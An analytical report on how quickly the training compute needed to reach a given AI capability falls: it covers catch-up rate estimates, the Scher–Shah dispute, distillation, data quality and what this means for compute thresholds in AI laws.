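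High benchmark scores can also come from training aimed at the benchmarks. The same work compared capability scores from benchmarks that AI companies publicise with scores from benchmarks they don't. Scores were 0.12 higher on average on the publicised benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies might also train for the kinds of question found in both groups, which the comparison would not detect.

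### A best guess of ten times a year

Ho's 2026 best guess is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. It includes post-training, so it should be higher than estimates for pre-training alone. Ho admits that the figure might change from one day to the next, and he helped produce two of the estimates it draws on, so it is more a summary of the evidence than an independent check.

The lower part of his range has the better support. Quite different methods, including direct matching of newer models with older ones, all give estimates of several times a year. A simple comparison that doesn't use the statistical models agrees. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among earlier GPT models, Ho's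 essay for Epoch AI estimates from this difference that the compute needed for a given score fell by 2 to 5 times a year. One pair of models and one exam are not enough to establish the rate, but this calculation does not depend on fitting a trend across many laboratories.

Progress may also have sped up, which would explain part of the gap between the 3 times a year measured up to 2023 and the much higher figures for later models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a break in the spring of 2024, after which the leading models' capability rose by 0.689 a year, compared with 0.352 before. If k is 0.168 and compute kept growing fourfold a year, the formula *a* = e^(g / k) / G implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about 2 times a year before the break and 15 times a year after it. This contrast is uncertain, because the method used to find the break also reported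 one 38% of the time, on average, in simulations with no acceleration. The calculation also assumes that neither k nor the growth of compute changed, and it attributes to better methods everything that reasoning models gained from post-training compute that was not counted.

Ho himself finds the higher rates hard to believe. If efficiency increased tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't seem different enough for that. He suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain and that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, but he is not convinced that these explanations are enough.

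## Measuring the rate from models that match earlier ones with less compute

All the statistical models depend on an assumption about how extra compute increases capability, but a more direct method avoids it. An analyst picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on a benchmark index, and lists every model that has reached at least that score, with its release date and estimated training compute. The analyst keeps the earliest model and each later one that used less compute than all those before it, then plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the rate. If the line falls by 1.2 powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16.

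In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It measures the least compute anyone has needed so far to reach a given level of performance, which is what a threshold's coverage depends on. But only a few models set a new low at any one level, so each line is based on very little data.

### A separate line for each score

In his December 2025 analysis for MIRI, Aaron Scher used this method to estimate that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index, using only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

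| Score reached | Models at or above it | Models on the line | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26 |
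| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2.1 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 5.7 |

The lines for 25 and 45 are the main reason why Scher's weighted average, 57, is so far above the median of 16.

The yearly rate of 30,000 comes from a line that covers less than seven months. The line falls about 300-fold over that period, so this rate assumes that the same pace continued for another five months.

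The lines for the lowest scores probably start too high. GPT-4 scored 21.5, but it is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the data contain hardly any weaker models from before 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. Starting the line for a score of 5 with GPT-4 overstates the compute needed to reach that score in 2023, and so exaggerates how much it fell afterwards.

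The line for a score of 20 is probably the most trustworthy. GPT-4 only just cleared that score, and the line spans more than two years and includes more models than any other. On this line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, a little under Ho's best guess of 10.

Scher also varied which models were included. With only the "confident" compute estimates, the median fell to 13 and the weighted average to 47. With every model that had any compute estimate, the median rose to 70, and one line, which started with xAI's Grok 4, gave a rate of about 10^16. With only models from July 2024 onwards, the median was 17 and the weighted average was 71.

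Since a single odd model can tilt a line, he also removed each model on a line in turn, worked out which models would then set the new lows, and refitted the line. At eight of the nine score levels up to 45, no single removal took the rate below about 8 times a year. At a score of 10, where only three models set the line, the rate ranged from 1.2 to about 10 million. Some removals raised the rate to about 9,500 at a score of 35 and 17,000 at 40. The test is decent evidence that the catch-up rate on this index was well above 3, but it gives very little indication of how far above. It also can't detect an error that affects many models in the same direction.

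*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar check in an appendix. The researchers sorted models into overlapping bands of capability score, each 0.3 units wide, and fitted a line wherever at least three models set successive lows in compute. Ten bands gave rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. Shifting the band slightly could change the rate greatly, from 300 times a year for scores of 1.3 to 1.6 to 10 times a year for scores of 1.4 to 1.7.

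They also held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose among models of similar size. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year. With their estimate of 0.168 for k, the gain from extra compute, that converts to e^(0.4 / 0.168), or about 11 times a year. It is reassuring that this agrees with the other median, but the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, which converts to a range of about 2 to over 10,000 times a year. The researchers called the direct method "quite unreliable" and based their main estimate of 6 times a year on the statistical model.

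### How one month can imply a rate in the millions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The two performed about equally well, and the Rosetta Stone researchers estimate that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would be 5^12 a year, or about 244 million. More recent figures from Epoch AI, which it labels speculative, put Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. The ratio is then 7.6, and the same calculation gives a yearly rate of more than 30 billion.

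OpenAI and xAI already had different methods before those four weeks, so the comparison treats a fivefold difference in compute between two companies as progress over time.

Suppose the first developer to reach a capability used D times as much compute as the best methods of the day required. If the most efficient developer matches it *t* years later, the compute has fallen by a factor of D × *a*^t. Converting this to a yearly rate means raising it to the power 1/*t*, which gives

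measured rate = *a* × D^(1/t)

If D is 10, the measured rate is about 3 times too high over two years, 10 times over one year, 100 times over six months and a trillion times over one month. The formula is exact only for a line through two models. Including more models reduces the error, but lines covering short periods still tend to have the largest errors. This is another reason to prefer MIRI's line for a score of 20. If GPT-4 used three times as much compute as it needed, correcting for that would lower the rate from 8.6 to about 5.4, while the same correction to a six-month line would divide the rate by nine.

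### The dispute over the high figures

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone analysis, challenged Scher's results in a public exchange. He argued that the high rates came from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, that had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. He wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like those and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

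Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim, but he pointed out that this was a large change to come from what was probably one model, Grok 3, and said he preferred the median.

His proposed split is also hard to apply, because catching up with Claude can look just as implausibly fast as catching up with Grok. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Three months later, an updated version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 142.2 with about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much.

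Scher acknowledged that the lines also leave out many closed models because they have no usable compute estimate. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute, so including it would have lowered the start of the line for 45 and flattened the slope. But Shah thought that missing closed models would more often make the measured rate too low.

Errors in the compute estimates are a subtler problem. The method keeps the lowest figure at each level, so a model is more likely to end up on the line if Epoch AI has underestimated its compute than if it has overestimated it. The lowest figure also tends to drop as more models arrive, even without any progress. Suppose every model at some level used the same compute and the estimates typically erred by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest estimate would be about a third of the true value after ten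 models and about a fifth after fifty. Scher's early runs gave rates as high as 200 because of a couple of wrong entries in the database, which he corrected by hand. Shah noticed that the very small 1.2-billion-parameter version of LG's EXAONE 4.0 was helping to set the line for a score of 25, and neither he nor Scher explained why it did so well.

Shah also objected that later models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, or to have seen the test questions in their training data. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. He had also acknowledged that the index favours recent models because it includes tasks that involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier.

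*How far behind are open models* provides some independent evidence of the size of this effect. It compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight whose questions are private. Most models with a reliable compute estimate are open-weight, because their developers publish the details needed to calculate one, so the models on Scher's lines probably look somewhat better than they are.

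Scher and Shah disagreed most about inference. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, where it may produce many times more text before it answers. He compared this to the arrival of the transformer, which everyone counts as progress. He also argued that running a model usually costs little compared with the budget of someone planning serious harm, and cited a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total cost of a result but no longer is. He thought running costs are large enough to matter on the most valuable tasks that models can do today.

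The cost of running benchmarks has fallen more slowly than Scher's training figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of reaching a given score, including all the text a reasoning model generates along the way. It estimates that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Scher took this as a small reason to lower his estimate, though it concerns using models rather than training them.

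These objections don't all matter equally for a compute threshold. A law that counts only training compute misses a model that reaches a worrying capability by reasoning for longer, so Scher is right to include that gain. Tuning to benchmarks is different, because the small model may lack the ability its score suggests. First models that used more compute than they needed, and errors in the estimates, distort the slope, mostly upwards. A rate of 16 is therefore a more defensible reading of his data than 57, and a rate nearer 10 is also easy to defend.

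Shah and Scher disagreed less than it seems from their argument. Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. Scher said he was not confident in any particular figure, only that the compute needed to match earlier models fell roughly 10- to 30-fold a year rather than 3-fold.

### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher turned his estimate into a testable prediction, and Shah responded with his own. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which had an AAII score of 65.9 and a training compute of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in Scher's data. Each predicted how little training compute a model would need to score 65 by 29 September 2026.

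| | Central forecast | Fall over the year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 times | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13 times | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

Shah added that the target would tend to overstate what he considers real progress. A 3-fold fall would reduce the figure to about 1.3 × 10^24, inside Scher's interval and just outside Shah's.

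The date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a result. One difficulty is that the index's scale has changed. In April 2026, Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026), which copies Artificial Analysis data, listed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2 (Non-reasoning)*, lists the closely related V3.2 at only 16, although part of that drop comes from switching reasoning off. Raschka's online gallery comparing model designs now uses version 5.0 of the index.

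Looking up the models that score 65 today would therefore set a much harder target. A fairer check would find the model with the least training compute among those that now score at least as well as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, although a new mix of benchmarks can change which models qualify. It would also be necessary to confirm whether the score of 65.9 belongs to V3.2-Exp or V3.2, because DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, the date Artificial Analysis gives, shortly before Scher last updated his data.

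The ECI gives a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists a score of 144 for the model. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 had all scored at least 144, but Epoch AI estimates that each took over 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so none of them lowered the compute figure for that score.

The most interesting candidate is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, which scored 144.9. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it. Its full label, 35B-A3B, means that only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time, the same number as in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If it took about as much compute as that older model, roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute requirement had fallen fivefold in five months. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens (fragments of words), as it did Qwen2.5-72B, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost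 exactly Shah's forecast. Both figures lie inside both intervals. Other developers had seven more months to lower the requirement further.

This is some evidence that the compute needed to match earlier models falls by more than a factor of 3 a year. It can't distinguish Shah's forecast from Scher's, mainly because the compute figure is missing.

### Lags in compute and lags in time

Researchers also describe catch-up as a lag, the time until a later model matches an earlier one. A lag is directly relevant to a compute threshold only if the training compute of both models is known, because the later model might have used at least as much compute as the earlier one.

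| Comparison | Time between them | Training compute (FLOP) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 months | 8.6 × 10^24, then 7.8 × 10^23 | Compute saved within one company |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 5.2 years | 3.1 × 10^23, then 5.5 × 10^23 | Capability gained at similar compute |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 1 month | 5.0 × 10^26, then 6.6 × 10^25 | Mostly a difference between companies |
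| Best closed and best open-weight models | 4 months | Not compared | Time between developers |
| Best models overall and best on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | Not compared | Time until ordinary users can run it |

The Qwen pair is the cleanest compute comparison. Alibaba made both models, so a difference between companies can't explain the gap, and Scher calculated both compute figures instead of taking them from the database. For Qwen2.5-72B, he multiplied 6 by 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, then added 10% for post-training. Compute fell elevenfold in 7.5 months, which is equivalent to about 46-fold a year.

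That rate needs qualifying, because the newer, smaller model did better partly by reasoning at length. It took an eleventh of the compute to train, but on the AAII tests it generated about 60 million tokens, against 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38, against $3.40. Longer reasoning can't account for the whole saving in training compute, though, because the two base models were also very close in capability before post-training.

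Benchmark tuning could also inflate the rate. If Qwen3's true lag were four months longer, which is the typical difference between lags measured on public and private benchmarks, the rate would fall from 46-fold to about 12-fold a year.

The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b instead holds compute roughly fixed while capability rises. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 to 5 times a year compounds to a total saving of about 40-fold to 4,000-fold over the five years. Because the interval is long, differences in how skilfully the two models were trained have little effect on the estimate. Even a tenfold difference would change the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.6. But the average includes years when progress may have been slower than it is now. OpenAI may also have used a larger model's outputs to train gpt-oss-20b, in which case the compute figure leaves out part of the compute needed to make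 it.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model measures only time, not compute. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher rather than plausibly as high given the uncertainty. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

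*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used one fixed version of the AAII and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. Both figures probably understate the gap between open and closed models, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

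A short open-weight lag is compatible with almost any catch-up rate, because open developers could keep pace by using more compute, in which case their models would stay above a threshold. But some match older closed models with far less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026 and was trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, scored slightly lower, at 147.4, with a speculative estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute figures show that the training compute needed for this level of capability fell below 10^25 FLOP in that time, which the lag alone could not show.

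Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

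The card's memory limits this comparison because it determines how large a model the card can run. Anyone with a suitable card can run gpt-oss-20b at home, but training it took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy a single A100 data-centre chip for about 55 years at its full rated speed.

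## Better data and distillation from larger models

A follower can match a leading model with much less compute partly because the leader has already shown what works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1. OpenAI also used compute on experiments that failed, which a count of the final model's compute excludes.

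Followers can also save computation by training on better text, as the leaders do, or on text written by a model stronger than their own, which the strongest laboratory can't do.

### What better data saves

A training step takes the same number of FLOP whether the model is processing spam or a clear worked example, but the model learns more from the worked example of what its developer wants. Removing poor text and writing better text therefore make each operation more useful.

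Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same design and training setup, and he credits the data. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge calls his own case "just vibes" and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

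Microsoft's phi models are the best-known example of the effect. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples of public Python code for educational value. They trained a simple classifier on the ratings and used it to cut the full collection from 35 billion tokens to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest of the training data, which consisted of at most a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises for a short final round of training.

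The resulting model, phi-1, solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, an open coding model released a month earlier, solved 33.6%. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP for phi-1 and 9 × 10^22 for StarCoder, over 200 times as much. Much of that difference reflects specialisation, since phi-1 learned only Python and StarCoder learned many languages. A fairer comparison is within the phi-1 work, where a small model trained on the unfiltered code stopped improving at about 12% on HumanEval, even after 200 billion tokens. Trained on the filtered code, it reached about 18% with well under half as many steps.

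In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran something close to the experiment Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public text collection. They trained combinations of the two at budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving in compute | Per year |
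|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer model recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

If the savings multiplied, the two changes together would have given a factor of about 44, so the savings overlap a good deal. A fall of 1.57 times a year is also slow, implying a half-life of about 18 months, compared with 7.6 months at the usual figure of 3 times a year.

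These runs used a millionth of the compute at the European threshold. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text, and that many model improvements only help at large scale. They did not test synthetic data, and most of their collections were different selections from the same web archive, which developers can filter only so many times. The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older set of pages linked from Reddit, probably because the tests were mostly English multiple-choice questions.

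*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar but rougher estimate. It considers nanochat, a small recent model that matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the cost, and guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 over seven years. According to the same essay, better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical work much more than the prediction of ordinary text. Data aimed at benchmark tasks could therefore explain part of the gap between Ho and colleagues' rate, which is based on text prediction, and the higher recent rates.

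### What distillation saves

Distillation goes further by training a smaller model, the student, on data that reflect what a larger model, the teacher, has already learned. In the original form, the student learns to copy the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word, whereas ordinary text shows only the word the writer chose. Today the term usually means training on text that a stronger model has written, including its reasoning. This requires only access to the stronger model.

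*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh et al., 2019), a widely cited early paper, describes distilling Google's BERT language model into one with 40% fewer parameters. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, DistilBERT scored 77.0 and BERT scored 79.5, which is the source of the claim that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance. That percentage makes the two models seem closer than they were, because ELMo, an older and weaker model, scored 68.7. DistilBERT kept about 77% of BERT's lead over ELMo.

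Ho's essay for Epoch AI puts the compute used to train DistilBERT at 3% of BERT's, but that figure comes from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 graphics processors for about 90 hours, or 720 processor-hours. That is 2.9% of the 24,576 processor-hours they give for RoBERTa, which trained on 1,024 processors for a day. The DistilBERT paper gives no compute figure for BERT.

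Even if the 3% figure is accurate, the saving depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. If the teacher takes 100 units of compute and the student takes 3, training both takes 103, slightly more than training the teacher alone. With the teacher's compute spread across its students, the total is 13 units each for ten students and 4 each for a hundred. A developer does save compute if it can use a teacher that someone else has trained, as followers usually can.

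Sanh and colleagues also initialized the student with weights from every second layer of BERT. Starting from random weights instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points. Developers who copy a closed model can't reuse its weights this way because they see only its output.

For current models, Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science.

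| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH alone, distillation seems to cut pre-training compute by a factor of a hundred or more, but on GPQA it cuts it only several-fold. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the reduction is several-fold and probably less than tenfold. Distillation needs a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

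### Following is not leading

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it can't by itself produce one that no model has. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, a student model can approach its performance with less, but using another 10^25 FLOP for distillation won't make the student better than its teacher. Distillation therefore raises the catch-up rate but not the frontier rate. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he told staff that the method could at best keep closing the gap with Claude.

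A distilled model can outperform its teacher on narrow tasks. phi-1 scored 50.6% on the HumanEval coding benchmark, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5, which wrote its training exercises. A White House memorandum in April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argued in reply that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Developers can also add reinforcement learning after distillation, so a distilled model isn't limited to what its teacher knew.

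Followers' total gain is easiest to estimate for China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts the current lag at 6 to 7 months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American work. It relies mainly on the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, which the institute estimates distillation shortens by about 6.5 months.

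If each month of lead is worth the same multiple of compute, half of a 16-fold advantage is a factor of 4. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also describes the gain as being like having four times as many chips. That agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold", but both estimates rely on experiments with R1, so they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's author thinks the full benefit of being a follower is somewhat larger, since followers also buy training data months later at lower prices and pick up research ideas. The author would also add about two months to the American lead because American companies hold back their best models before release.

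American laboratories are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic claims that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting suspicious users have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. In principle this could test the estimate, but the United States tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the lag grows to nine months, as that article suggests it might, it will be hard to tell which measure caused the increase.

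### Whether distilled models belong in the rate

Scher's analysis for MIRI includes distilled models and finds a much higher rate than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which excludes them. Other differences between the two analyses also affect the gap, and the exclusion is imperfect because developers rarely disclose whose output they trained on.

Leaving distilled models out makes sense for researchers measuring how fast methods improve. They belong in the calculation for a regulator whose law counts only the student's compute, because the threshold loses coverage when a distilled model falls below it. But treating the compute saved by distillation as part of a yearly rate can mislead, because much of the saving arrives at once. If distillation cuts compute by a factor of 4, a trend line ending in a distilled model overstates the yearly rate 2-fold over two years and 16-fold over six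 months.

It is better to apply the factor once:

coverage window = ln(F0 / (4 × T)) / ln *a*

At *a* = 3, a capability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP stays above 10^26 for about 1.5 years without distillation, but only about two and a half months with it. It stays above 10^25 for 3.6 years without distillation and 2.3 years with it. These figures leave out the time a follower needs to collect the text and train.

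A single factor may still overstate how long the threshold keeps its coverage. As the leaders' models improve, the available teachers get further ahead of an old capability, and their students may need less and less compute to reach it. The shorter window also depends on access to a teacher. If the leading developer keeps its model private or prevents distillation, the longer window applies until someone else trains a suitable teacher.

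### What the laws count

The Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers follow the AI Act's recital in counting the computation a teacher model uses to generate synthetic data. The recital doesn't mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so R1 would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4 billion tokens. Training R1 took more than 10,000 times as much. R1 would have to write about 135 trillion tokens for the writing alone to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer who distils a closed model would also struggle to calculate how much compute it used to generate the tokens, because companies such as Anthropic don't publish the size of their models.

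California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law doesn't list a separate teacher model's training or the generation of synthetic data, so if a student model is trained from scratch on another model's output, only the student's own compute counts.

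Counting all of the teacher's training compute would put every student of a 10^26 FLOP model above the threshold, including a tiny one that a university group made in an afternoon. New York's legislature tried a middle course in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a covered model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, so the clause is better read as a possible design than as settled law. A regulator applying it would also have to show that a model was distilled. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* notes that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could pick that up from ordinary web pages.

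## Why efficiency gains may be smaller for small training budgets

Under the half-life formula, cutting the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP takes as long as cutting it from 10^23 to 10^22, because both are tenfold reductions. But some training methods save only a small share of the compute on a small run and a much larger share on a large one. If most progress comes from such methods, the compute needed for a capability falls more slowly the further it has already fallen.

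### A gain that depends on the compute level

Researchers usually give the value of a new method as a single number, its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to do as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (November 2025, later revised), instead uses a function f(C), which lets the gain vary with training compute. A developer using the new method needs only C / f(C) FLOP to match a model trained with the old method on C FLOP.

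To see why the gain might vary, plot a model's prediction error (its loss, L) against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. Subtract from the loss a floor, E, that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a given method, the points then fall roughly on a straight line:

L − E = A / C^s

Here s is the steepness of the line and A sets its position. If the old and new methods have the same s, their lines are parallel. The new line lies a fixed distance to the left of the old one, so f(C) is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the distance between them grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

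f(C) = constant × C^(1 − s_old / s_new)

When the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017. They estimated s at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The exponent in f(C) is then about 0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. With their fitted values for A, the advantage grows from about 7 times at 10^16 FLOP to about 340 times at 10^22 FLOP.

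### The MIT experiments

The researchers first tested individual improvements on a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model at that loss is very weak, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. A newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple function that shapes each unit's output) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each stage of training, made less than 5% difference.

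Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a total saving of 21.7 times, but the complete modern Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. (Another passage in the same revision gives 16.7 and 6.3.) The components of a modern design suit one another, so putting one old part back does more damage than it would in an old design. Multiplying together the gains that researchers claim for their own inventions therefore overstates progress.

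Gundlach and colleagues then included other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought their estimate of the total efficiency gain to about 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

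Most of the missing progress may come from gains that grow with scale. When the researchers trained the LSTM and an early version of the Transformer at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a stronger performance level. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and got an advantage of 352 times.

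They found one other change whose value depends strongly on scale. Developers had followed a 2020 recipe that made large models too big for the amount of text they trained on, until Hoffmann and colleagues published a better balance in 2022. The two recipes do about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one needs 3.7 times less compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Including another factor of 2.6 from gains that don't vary with scale, the total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. That is 6.5 times less than the 22,000, though the abstract gives a total of 6,930. At 10^16 FLOP, the researchers think the gain over a decade could be only 20 times, less than the 32 times they expect from better hardware.

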